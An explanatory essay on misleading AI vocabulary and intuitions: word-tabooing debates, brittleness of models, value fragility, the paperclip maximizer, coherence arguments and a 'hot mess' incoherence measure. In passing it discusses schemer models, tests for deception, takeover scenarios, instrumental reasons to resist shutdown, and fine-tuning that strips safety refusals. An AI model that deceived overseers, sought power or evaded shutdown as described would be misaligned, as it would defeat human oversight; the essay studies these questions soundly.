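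In the same essay, Yudkowsky mocks people who build a "massively parallel neural net, just like the human brain" and are shocked when little happens. Large neural networks have since become the basis of the most capable AI systems, but he was right that a resemblance to the brain was a poor reason to expect success. Their success makes his demand harder to meet, because developers can describe the training process exactly and still not know how the finished network does most of what it does. Someone who taboos "understands" may have no mechanism to put in its place, and may have to describe behaviour instead, such as which questions the model answers correctly and whether rewording them changes its answers.

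### Turner's charge against alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In 2024 Alex Turner, who works in the field, accused the field of repeating the mistake McDermott had described. His post *Dreams of AI alignment* lists about twenty suspect terms, including "agent", "power-seeking", "utility", "optimal", "objective", "reward" and "shoggoth", a fictional monster that some people use as an image of a language model. Turner says he was misled too, and in the comments he estimates that these "word games" wasted about 3,000 hours of his life.

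One example is "predictor". Pretraining adjusts a network to predict text, so people call the result a predictor, and some then argue that it merely predicts human values and does not act on them. Stated without the word, the premise is that developers adjusted the weights until the network gave high probabilities to the words that came next. This describes how the network was made. The argument also needs evidence about what guides the network's outputs when it works as an assistant.

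Another example concerns "schemers", models that behave well only to get an opportunity later, and "saints", models that have the aims their developers intended. People speculate about which is simpler because they think training favours simple solutions. A single short word describes each, but the length of the word is unrelated to how complicated a network has to be to behave that way. Turner complains that some of these people don't know the existing research on which solutions training favours.

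Turner's strongest claim is that much of the case for accidental harm from AI comes down to "a set of subtle word games". He does not defend it in the post, and when a commenter challenged it, he replied that he was only mentioning another of his beliefs and had not meant the post to support it. His list is good evidence that the field's vocabulary could mislead people. To show that the case for risk depends on that vocabulary, he would have to find steps in the main arguments that fail when reworded.

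The researcher Ryan Greenblatt made roughly this point in the comments. He thought the relevant researchers already know the terms are suggestive, and that the terms do little harm to people who have used them enough in technical work. McDermott had also described most AI researchers as "aware of the pitfalls". But he admitted to making the mistakes himself, as Jocelyn Paine (2009) notes in a blog post about the paper, so awareness evidently does not always prevent them.

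Greenblatt also argued that the more careful arguments still hold when reworded. He and Turner discussed a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which a model trained without special precautions eventually takes power. Turner thought that she relied heavily on the word "reward", and that without it there is less reason to single out particular long-term goals. Greenblatt answered that her argument would still hold if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Neither of them rewrote the argument step by step in the exchange, which would have tested his claim. Greenblatt agreed that many specific arguments for accident risk are poor, but he blamed careless reasoning in general rather than word games.

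Another commenter wanted people to criticise arguments rather than words. In mathematics, "expectation" means an average weighted by probability, and this commenter never confuses it with the feeling of expecting something. Turner answered that he usually criticises a word only after seeing a mistake in reasoning. He had often talked to people whose words seemed bad and found errors that matched the words, which is relevant testimony, though an outsider cannot check it.

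Some terms probably mislead more than others. One researcher considered "optimizer", "agent" and "utility" among the worst on Turner's list and proposed adding "goal" and "deception". Most of these words concern agency, which makes them riskier than a word like "attention". Few people infer from "attention" that a model is dangerous, but someone who grants that a model has a "goal" has already accepted part of an argument about what it will do. The same researcher had seen these confusions mostly among newcomers, who tend to hear shortened versions of the arguments, and much less among senior researchers.

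Tabooing a word can make an argument harder to follow. Turner replaces "optimal" with "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations", which roughly means a model that further training no longer changes. The phrase is informative because training can stop improving a model long before it is the best possible one, but commenters complained that several such phrases in a row use up working memory. One suggested asking for an example instead. If someone says that "unbounded optimization" leads to a takeover, the example might be an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible and uses every available resource to do so. A critic can then ask why a trained system would want that.

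Another commenter worried that replacing everyday words with more exact terms gives a false sense of knowledge. "Trained by reinforcement learning" is more precise than "agent", but it leaves out what people were trying to ask about, and nobody yet has a good general account of what makes something an agent.

### Two meanings at once

Turner was mainly concerned with researchers misleading themselves. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that researchers and companies also gain from words that mislead others. Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings, and it is usually innocent. They call it strategic when speakers benefit from conveying more than one meaning. Their term "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", means using a technically redefined word for its familiar associations while being able to fall back on the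 technical meaning if challenged.

"Reasoning" is one example. Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They left open whether the network was really reasoning, but their paper's title says the method "Elicits Reasoning". Other terms sound reassuring rather than impressive. "Alignment" suggests harmony with human values, but a developer may have shown only that a model does well on a narrow proxy for those values, such as a score based on people's preferences between answers.

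For LaCroix and colleagues, it is enough that the effect is foreseeable and that institutions reward it, even if no one intends to deceive. This is fairer to individuals, but it makes the charge harder to test, because a researcher who uses "reasoning" with a caveat may lack a better word. Their evidence comes from examples in papers, company statements and headlines, and a headline does not show what its readers came to believe.

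Plainer words can mislead too. LaCroix and colleagues observe that developers of older, rule-based systems would have called "misaligned" behaviour a bug, but "bug" wrongly suggests a faulty written instruction. They also describe an "agentic" system as simply a loop that generates text, uses tools such as other programs, stores the results and repeats until a stopping condition is met. The description is accurate, but "simply" implies that such a loop cannot pursue a goal. A chess program also runs in a loop, and an opponent who ignores that it is playing to win will predict its moves badly.

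*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, September 2026) reviews 21 concerns about attributing human qualities to AI and groups them into five categories, from mistaken beliefs to effects on institutions. Like McDermott, it warns that experts can beg the question by using words that imply AI has the understanding or agency in dispute. Even the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" can encourage readers to imagine a speaker who means something by it.

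But Freire and colleagues do not conclude that all such descriptions are wrong. They separate a system's observable behavior from claims about the capacities behind it, and they want evidence for each capacity. For example, they define an "agentic tool" as a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy, without assuming that it has human-like intentions or moral responsibility. The review surveys the literature selectively, so it is more useful for its distinctions than for measuring how common or serious each problem is.

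### Harmless, misleading and accurate labels

Like any metaphor, a label can be harmless, as "expectation" is in a calculation, or can hide a missing step, as "predictor" does in the argument about human values. Some labels start out wishful and become accurate because the systems change. McDermott joked that if "mechanical translation" had been called "word-by-word text manipulation", its researchers might still have had government funding. That name suited the programs of the time. "Translation" is now accurate, because current language models translate whole documents and take account of context.

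The word "learning" can be harmless in one sentence and misleading in the next. *AnthroScore* (2024), which measures how far research papers describe technology in human terms, lists "learn" as the top verb in its most human-like category. Mitchell argues that machine learning does not really resemble learning in people or animals. That difference does no harm in a report that a model "learned to identify birds" and now labels 95% of new photographs correctly, because the researchers could write instead that training changed the model's weights and give the same figure.

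Suppose someone argues that people may learn from books without asking the authors, that language models learn from books, and that developers therefore need no permission to train on them. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) warns that words such as "learn" and "memorize" can lead people to assume that a model works by the same mechanisms as a human mind. Without the word "learn", the second premise is that a company copied the books and used the copies to adjust a network's weights. The conclusion might still be correct, but it now needs a reason why that kind of copying is allowed. Writers who object to the training can make a similar mistake with "memorize". Machine-learning researchers define the word precisely enough to measure memorization, and the workshop report points out that imitating a style does not count.

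"The chatbot learns from its mistakes" is false of a chatbot that has fixed weights and keeps no record of past conversations, because a user's correction is lost when the next conversation begins. The sentence can become true if developers let the chatbot save notes and consult them later, since it can then avoid repeating the mistake, which is what most people would mean by the sentence.

Researchers might use "deception" for any false statement by a model whose other answers show that it has the correct information. The word is harmless as a name for that measurement. But the measurement alone doesn't show that the model is hiding long-term aims from its developers, since training that favours pleasing answers could produce the same false statement. Someone who replies that a model cannot deceive anyone because it only predicts text is also skipping a step.

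The everyday word fits if the model makes the false statement because of what the listener will then believe. Researchers can test for this by changing the situation, for example by telling the model that the listener already knows the truth, and checking whether the false statement disappears. They have to repeat the test for each new model, because a new model may show this pattern even if its predecessor did not.

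## The idea that digital things are brittle

Many people expect digital things to be brittle, meaning that a small change makes them fail badly. They learn this from ordinary programs. One missing bracket in a file of ten thousand lines may stop a program from starting, whereas a reader hardly notices a missing comma in a novel.

The expert systems of the 1980s strengthened the idea that digital things are brittle. These rule-based programs could give absurd answers outside their narrow subjects, with no indication that anything was wrong. Douglas Lenat, who began the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers common sense, gave the example of a medical program that receives a description of a rusty car and diagnoses measles. The program applies its rules about reddish spots to the car because it has no rule for checking whether the patient is a person.

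Digital things are not necessarily brittle. A compact disc, for example, plays through small scratches because it stores extra information that the player uses to reconstruct the missing parts. Most programs and rule sets have no such redundancy.

When people apply this expectation to AI, they tend to run together five claims:

1. A small change to a model's weights breaks it.
2. A small change to its input breaks it.
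3. It takes instructions literally.
4. Engineers can locate its faults and patch them.
5. A small error in its values ruins the outcome.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model could keep working after its weights are damaged and still fail when a user rewords a question. People who fear AI often rely on the claims about literalness and values, while people who don't fear it often rely on the claim about patching.

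### Small changes to the weights

Deleting half the instructions in an ordinary program at random would almost certainly stop it from working, but language models can be much less brittle. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) set at least half of the weights to zero in two models with about 175 billion weights each. They adjusted the remaining weights to compensate, without retraining, and the models predicted text almost as well as before.

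Gromov and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole layers, the successive stages of a network's calculation, from language models. With a little further training to repair the damage, some models could lose up to half their layers before their scores on question-answering tests fell sharply. Such tests can miss damage to longer reasoning, but a conventional program with half its stages missing would not run well enough to be tested. Each layer adds a correction to a running result and passes it on, so the later layers still receive most of what they need when one is missing.

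*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu et al., 2024) reports an exception. Setting a single weight to zero, out of about seven billion, made the model produce gibberish and reduced its scores on multiple-choice tests to the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did far less harm. The crucial weight produces one extremely large value early in the calculation, which the later layers depend on.

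The two findings are compatible because a model has only a handful of such weights, so random damage would almost never hit one. Language models tolerate most small changes to their weights, but a few changes that someone would have to look for can break them.

We can learn little about misalignment from either finding, since a model that produces gibberish is useless rather than dangerous. A more worrying change would alter a model's behaviour but leave its abilities intact. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with many harmful requests of the kind it had previously refused. Here too, the researchers had chosen the change for its effect.

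### Small changes to the input

The classic evidence that neural networks are brittle when their input changes comes from image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that a network classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They changed every pixel by an amount too small to see, and the network then classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

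The explanation is mostly arithmetic. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of 150,000 input numbers by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Someone who knows the weights can raise each input by 0.007 where the weight is positive and lower it by 0.007 where the weight is negative. Every change then increases the total, which rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 10.5. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the total would typically move by about 0.03. An attacker who knows the weights therefore has several hundred times as much effect as random noise of the same size.

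The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that image classifiers can be dependable enough for real use even though they remain vulnerable to images that would not fool a person. Such images, known as adversarial examples, do not show that classifiers fail whenever a picture is slightly blurred or dusty.

With language models, the usual worry is that ordinary rewording can cause errors, even without an attacker. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell describes how Apple researchers tested models by adding irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but a model that subtracts the small ones gets 185. Every model tested did substantially worse with such additions.

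More recent models do better, though not perfectly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions consist of 136 originals and three close variants of each. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But when models had to answer all four versions of a question correctly, four times each, the average fell to 86%.

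The second measure is very strict. The researchers ran each question six times and calculated the chance that four runs drawn from the six would all be correct. If a model makes one mistake in its 24 runs on a family, its single-try accuracy is 96%, but its score on this measure is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs for the question with the mistake leave out the incorrect run.

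Some failures on this measure occur even when the input stays the same. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time with identical wording. The first kind can be real brittleness. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three questions accounted for 11 combined. The second kind is inconsistency, which ordinary programs rarely show.

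The result looks less peculiar to machines when compared with human performance. People who answered the original questions once each, without tools, were right 91% of the time, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least three out of four people solved. If a person had a 91% chance of answering each of four variants correctly and the errors were independent, they would get all four right about 68% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because people's errors are probably not independent and nobody tested people on the variants. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, which made the set harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be.

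The errors seldom look like a program crashing. In 40% of failures, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. About three-quarters of wrong answers came from misreading an image. Today's best models are fairly robust to small changes in text, less robust to changes in pictures, and not reliable enough for tasks that require an error rate below 1%.

### Taking instructions literally

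An ordinary program does what its code specifies, whether or not the programmer meant it. Genies in stories treat wishes the same way, and Yudkowsky wrote an influential story of this kind in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A man's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he has a device that makes any outcome he specifies come true. He asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body through the air, which meets the request exactly.

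The moral of Yudkowsky's story was that no wish is safe unless the genie shares all of the wisher's standards of judgement. The web page *value is complex and fragile* repeats this moral with "AI" in place of "genie". That substitution needs an argument, because the device in the story does not model what the man wants and can only match outcomes to his specification.

Current language models are very different in this respect. Pretraining gives them a vast record of people making vague requests and others working out what they meant, and fine-tuning favours the answers that users wanted. If someone asks a chatbot how to get their mother out of a burning building, it will tell them to call the fire brigade.

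When models do misread a question, they sometimes read it too loosely rather than too literally. An AI judge estimated that in about 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, a model gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle even though the question had changed the riddle's key condition. A literal-minded machine would have noticed the change, but these models went by what such a question usually means.

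The genie story can still support a different worry, which Carlsmith describes with the phrase "the genie knows but doesn't care". An AI system might understand perfectly well what people want and do something else, and good reading comprehension is no evidence against that. Carlsmith does think early understanding helps somewhat, because training can build on concepts such as honesty and helpfulness that models acquire during pretraining, before developers try to shape their behaviour. But anyone who uses the story to predict that an AI will be indifferent has to explain where the indifference comes from, because literal-mindedness no longer explains it.

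### Finding and fixing faults

Thinking of AI as a digital thing has so far mostly made it seem more fragile than it is, but it also makes people too calm about whether its faults can be fixed. After decades of news about software failures, the public knows that bugs can do serious harm and that engineers can usually find and fix them.

When a programmer fixes the faulty line in an ordinary program, that bug won't return unless somebody puts it back. A language model has no such line to fix, and nobody could check all the text it was trained on. One public dataset, FineWeb, contains roughly 11 trillion words, which would take a person about 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute.

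Developers therefore tend to train the model further on examples of better behaviour and then test it again. The tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. *Humanity's First Exam* illustrates how easily they can miss a fault. Among the 12 best models, when a model made any mistake in a family of four questions, its mistakes were confined to one question in 61% to 85% of cases, so a developer who checked only the other three would have found nothing wrong.

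Researchers can sometimes locate specific things in a network. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) found where a model stored certain facts and changed weights there so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But a disposition, such as deceiving people when it is advantageous, is much broader than a single fact, and a developer would have to know it was there before trying to remove it.

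Some evidence also supports the expectation that AI will become more reliable over time, as software often does. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 met the strict standard of *Humanity's First Exam* on 50% of families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, on 74%. Retraining can reduce the number of faults without anyone identifying any of them. But it cannot assure developers that a particular dangerous fault is gone, whereas a programmer can get that assurance by rewriting a line of code.

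### The argument that value is fragile

The claim about values has the most influence on debates about catastrophe. Yudkowsky made the best-known case for it in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He concluded that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that guide it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He wrote that a full defence would cover three-quarters of his blog posts, but the argument has four main premises.

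The first is that human values have many parts, which no simple rule captures. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* puts this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. On this view, even the shortest program for human values would be long.

The second premise is that losing some single parts of human values would make the future almost worthless. Yudkowsky gives three examples. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay one perfect experience forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery or friendship, but not real discoveries or friends, might live in a permanent illusion. A mind that did not value conscious experience might fill the universe with achievements that nobody was there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last case is possible.

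The third premise is that nothing would restore the missing part. People often object that a superintelligence would see that endless repetition is pointless. Yudkowsky replies that human boredom is a product of our particular evolution. An efficient agent without it would explore until further exploration was no longer worthwhile, then repeat the best option it had found. It would have no reason to correct its goals, because it would judge any correction by the goals it already had.

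Yudkowsky mostly assumes the fourth premise, that an agent with these goals will control the future and pursue them as far as possible. Without this premise, the flaw does much less harm. For example, a shopkeeper who never gets bored may run a dull shop, but the rest of the town is unaffected.

The first premise is plausible, and the third is right that intelligence alone does not supply human values. The second is more doubtful. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith points out that some people, including friends of his, would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or a happy illusion. If Yudkowsky is right, their values would ruin the future as thoroughly as a machine's. Carlsmith adds that if any slight difference in values is fatal under extreme optimization, most humans would be disastrous rulers by one another's standards, and a person might not even trust their own future self. One could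 accept that conclusion or reply that human values converge on reflection, but Carlsmith notes that convergence is an empirical claim nobody has established.

None of the four premises is about computers breaking, and the argument would apply equally to an all-powerful emperor who had lost the capacity for boredom. But its supporters have often illustrated it with digital examples. Issawiki's *One wrong number problem* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly may not connect you to someone 90% similar to him. Elsewhere he imagines an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and says its value falls off rapidly as someone begins to mutate it.

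The phone number illustrates the conclusion without supporting it. Dialing one wrong digit reaches a stranger because phone companies do not give similar numbers to similar people. But two people with similar values will usually make similar choices in everyday situations. Yudkowsky needs the fourth premise to show that this similarity would disappear if a powerful AI were acting on the values, and the phone number is irrelevant to that premise.

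### Generated faces and the highest score

The digital picture had more influence on ideas about how an error would arise. *Complexity of value* explains the first premise by observing that a philosopher's list of the things people value would not fit into one page of Python code. Someone who imagines programmers writing out human values naturally worries that they will leave one out.

The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that machine learning makes a different kind of error. Human faces could equally be called fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face, yet networks that generate pictures of faces almost never omit the nose. Grace compares that omission to a child's mistake when drawing from memory, and leaving out boredom to an adult's mistake when writing down human values from memory. She guesses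 that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009. A network that learned values from many examples would be more likely to get all of them slightly wrong than to miss one entirely.

Yudkowsky's examples provide little evidence about errors of that kind. A later version of the boredom example is more relevant, since its aliens feel some boredom, but much less than humans do. Grace asks for a concrete example of a value system so close to a human one that training would produce it, yet still catastrophic. She also points out that people's values differ, so an AI's need not match anyone's exactly. The important question is how close they must be, and nobody knows the answer. She allows for one serious exception, a model that only pretends to share its developers' values, since its real aims could be arbitrarily far from theirs.

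The usual answer to Grace is that producing typical faces is the wrong test. A generator produces pictures like those in its training data, while an AI that pursued a goal would look for whatever scored highest on its learned measure of value. When researchers have searched for the image that a classifier scores highest as a dog or a face, they have often found strange patterns that no person would recognize as either. These patterns are also adversarial examples, but an AI pursuing a goal would do the searching itself.

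Carlsmith says the closest thing to a formal version of this answer is "extremal Goodhart", named after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Suppose that each option open to an AI has a true value U and a learned score V = U + E, where E is an error, and that U and E both average zero. If U and E are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, an option with score v has an expected true value of v/2. Half of the apparent gain is error, but searching harder still finds better options. If enormous errors are instead rare but much more common than a bell curve allows, the very highest scores almost always come from such errors, and the expected true value of those options falls back towards zero, the average for all options. An average arrangement of matter contains nothing anyone would care about, so the result is a worthless future.

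Whether value is fragile in this way therefore depends on the size and pattern of the errors, how far the AI searches beyond familiar cases, and whether it searches for a maximum at all. The usual argument does not settle these points, and Carlsmith says its supporters need to explain much better when and why the learned score diverges from the true value.

Defenders of Grace's view can add that modern image generators are useful because they do not search for the highest score. They follow a user's description while staying close to realistic images. An AI could plan similarly, favouring good plans among those that people might plausibly make. Critics reply that this gives up quality for familiarity, and that the most valuable plans may be unlike anything people have tried. Both sides could be right, and developers would then have to choose between safer systems and more inventive ones.

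Yudkowsky has changed his emphasis. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that current methods are too crude to produce the near miss he described in 2009, an AI that cares about love and happiness but not about music. He now expects a system to get some values roughly right on the training cases, but the outcomes it would most prefer elsewhere to be very different from what its developers hoped. His argument is now about generalization and no longer depends on developers leaving a value off a list.

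### How exact safe motivations must be

In a more recent essay, a reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith asks whether safety requires an AI to have exactly the right values. For the sake of argument, he accepts that slightly wrong values would lead to a worthless future if a powerful AI optimized the world for them. But he thinks developers should aim instead for an AI that follows instructions and refuses any option that involves seizing power. Such an AI has to recognise actions it should reject, but it does not have to know what the best possible future looks like.

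He compares this to the difference between recognising cats and creating the most cat-like image possible. A classifier whose concept of a cat is quite unlike a human's can still label nearly every real photograph correctly. Creating the most cat-like image requires a much closer match to the human concept, because the search leads directly to images where the two concepts differ.

The same goes for honesty. Imagine an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If the AI uses schmonesty to rule out actions, the mismatch causes trouble only when the two concepts differ and a dangerous option is available. Even an AI that always took the most schmonest action would not necessarily have a reason to take over the world, whereas almost any ambitious long-term goal gives an AI some reason to seek power. People's ideas of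 honesty also differ in unusual cases, but they still manage to trust one another in most situations.

Carlsmith says he has seen arguments for the fragility of value but no comparable argument that this kind of obedience is fragile. Such an argument would have to show that a small error in an AI's reasons for obeying usually leads to a catastrophic bid for power, even when the error made no difference to the AI's behavior in training. It would also have to be consistent with how well current models behave in situations their training did not cover.

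The reply has limits, several of which Carlsmith raises himself. People will want some AIs to pursue long-term goals, such as making money over ten years, and those goals will give the AIs reasons to violate the prohibitions. An AI that will not lie may find a harmful plan that involves no lying. A prohibition may also be too weak when the stakes are high, or so strong that the AI becomes too cautious to be useful. In each case the AI is searching for a gap, as an attacker searches for an adversarial example, so the comparison with classifying photographs is less reassuring.

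The required reliability is also far higher than for photographs. If a model rejected dangerous options 999 times in 1,000, and its failures were independent, it would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one of the next 1,000. Carlsmith thinks people could cope with occasional failures in AIs of intermediate ability, because developers can restrict what those systems can do and use the many copies that still follow instructions to help deal with the few that do not. But he thinks it would be "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange, poorly understood motives to keep systems more capable than humans in check, and he wants earlier AIs to help researchers find an alternative before anyone has to try it.

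## The idea that an optimizer is single-minded

The argument that value is fragile assumes an AI that searches for the highest score on some measure. Many people expect trained models to do this because training is a search for a high score. Researchers call that search optimization, and they often call the resulting system an "optimizer". In everyday English, the word suggests something that wants one thing and never has enough of it. Some researchers have recently described AI systems in the opposite way, as a "hot mess" that fails in too many different ways to pursue anything for long. Both terms suggest more about what AI systems want than the evidence supports.

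### Three things called an optimizer

A training algorithm such as gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights that give a low loss. Its search ends when training ends.

A trained system may also search, by comparing possible actions and choosing one that leads to a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, calls such a system a "mesa-optimizer". The paper points out that a thing can be a product of optimization without optimizing anything itself. Engineers have optimized bottle caps to keep water in bottles, for example, but the caps do not search for ways to do this.

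A maximizer is an agent that chooses whatever action it expects to score highest on one fixed measure. How dangerous a maximizer is depends on which actions it considers. A route-finding app picks the fastest available route, but its options don't include removing other cars from the road.

When people go from "optimization produced this model" to "this model will pursue one goal without limit", they usually leave out most of the steps:

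1. A training algorithm adjusted the model's weights until its outputs scored well.
2. The model produces those outputs by searching for actions that lead to a goal.
3. It has the same goal in every situation.
4. The goal concerns the world at large, beyond the task in hand.
5. The model always prefers more of what it wants, and nothing else it cares about holds it back.
6. The model will therefore pursue one goal without limit.

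Only the first step describes how developers make models. Each of the next four needs its own support.

Good results do not prove that a system searches. A programmer can work out the best move for each of the 5,478 positions that can arise in noughts and crosses and store the moves in a table. A program that only looks up moves in this table will never lose. Such a table would be impossibly large for chess, so a network that plays chess well must do more than look up moves, and there is some evidence that it searches internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studied a network that picks its move without any programmed search. On a set of chess puzzles, the researchers could use the network's internal values to predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. This suggests that the network had learned to look ahead, though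 only in chess.

Showing that a system is an optimizer does not show that it has a single goal. The same language model can argue for a tax in one conversation and against it in the next, depending on what the user asks for. Both responses might serve one aim, such as pleasing the user, but that claim needs evidence. A goal can also be limited. For example, a person who wants a cup of tea usually makes one and stops.

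### What the paperclip maximizer shows

The best-known maximizer is an imaginary superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2003. Its top goal is to make paperclips, and it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the example again to illustrate two claims. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The second is that agents with very different final goals have the same reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both help them achieve nearly any goal.

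Bostrom also considered whether a modest goal would be safe. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make a million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it may keep building better equipment to check, using up the Earth's resources to raise its confidence from 99.99% to 99.999%. The goal limits the number of paperclips, but the AI is still maximizing its probability of success.

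The paperclip thought experiment, like Yudkowsky's example of endless repetition, is a good answer to people who expect a superintelligence to see that its goal is pointless. Paperclips stand for any goal that leaves out what people care about, so it doesn't matter that no company would build a paperclip machine.

But Bostrom assumes an agent with one unlimited goal and asks what it would do. The example gives no evidence that training produces such agents. He did argue separately in 2014 that a programmer in a hurry would tend to choose a simple goal, because simple goals are easier to code and to learn. The part about coding fits an AI whose programmers write down its goal. Nobody writes a goal into the weights of a language model, and the model's training covers a vast range of human concerns before developers try to shape its conduct. Anyone who uses the paperclip maximizer as a forecast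 therefore has to explain how that kind of training would lead to a single overriding goal.

### Whether capable agents must maximize something

Some people have tried to fill the gap in the argument with mathematics. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny each time to swap a fruit for one it prefers. A trader can lead it from an apple to a cherry to a banana and back to the apple, at a cost of three pennies, and then start again. A capable agent would presumably not let this happen.

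In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents whose preferences avoid such circles. If an agent can rank all the gambles open to it and its ranking meets a few conditions of consistency, then it is possible to give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its utility)

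The utilities come from the agent's own choices. The best outcome can be given a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a guaranteed holiday and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the holiday has a utility of 0.7.

The argument for danger is then that highly capable agents will not waste resources through inconsistency, so they will maximize expected utility, and that an agent maximizing a utility function even slightly different from ours will be as ruthless as the paperclip maximizer.

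In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that lies on the ground and twitches maximizes a function that assigns 1 to each action the robot actually takes, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to any other action. The robot gets the highest possible score at every moment, and no trader can exploit it. If every possible behaviour counts as maximizing expected utility, knowing that an AI does so doesn't help us predict what it will do.

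The theorem leaves open what the agent's preferences are about. The trader's trick works only on an agent that cares which fruit it ends up with. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up where they started, but they got the time in Paris that they wanted. An AI could likewise care about keeping its promises or following instructions, and do so consistently, without trying to fill the world with anything. The phrase "utility maximizer" hides this possibility because it brings to mind an agent piling up a substance called utility.

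Shah still thought that people might well build AI systems that pursue goals, but that the case for expecting this has to rest on facts about people and training, which the theorem does not contain.

Grace agrees that consistency proves nothing about goals but thinks it still makes some behaviour more likely. She describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. An observer could invent preferences that justify all three choices, but that would not remove any conflict inside the assistant. If it really wants its user to have both a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it makes such choices. So do its developers, and a competitor whose assistant wastes less money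 has an advantage.

Grace expects systems that become more consistent to keep roughly the same aims but waste less effort, and so pursue those aims more forcefully. This is plausible, though she doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards consistency is. Humans still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure also acts on the preferences a system already has, without determining what they are, so an assistant that mostly wants to follow instructions would, on her account, become better at following them. Her argument therefore supports the idea that capable systems will have steadier aims, but it doesn't show that those aims will be few, unlimited or hostile to people.

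### Measuring a "hot mess"

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question by measuring how models fail. If a model pursues the wrong goal, they reasoned, it should make the same kind of mistake each time it attempts a task. If it is a hot mess, its mistakes should vary. They used a standard formula from statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers defined incoherence as Variance / Error, the share of the error that comes from variance. A score of 0 means the model always errs in the same way, and 1 means its errors cancel out on average.

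Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10. The first three models below are easy to work out by hand, and the fourth has a bias of 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 10⁻³.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Answers 8 and 12 equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Answers 10 and 14 equally often | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Almost always very close to 10 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | about 0.001 | 0.999999999 |

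The incoherence measure describes the make-up of a model's errors, not their size. The fourth model is by far the most accurate, typically missing by about 0.03, but its incoherence score is close to the maximum, while the model that always answers 12 counts as perfectly coherent.

A model can also become more incoherent as it improves. If its squared bias falls from 0.4 to 0.01 and its variance from 0.1 to 0.04, its error drops from 0.5 to 0.05, but its incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

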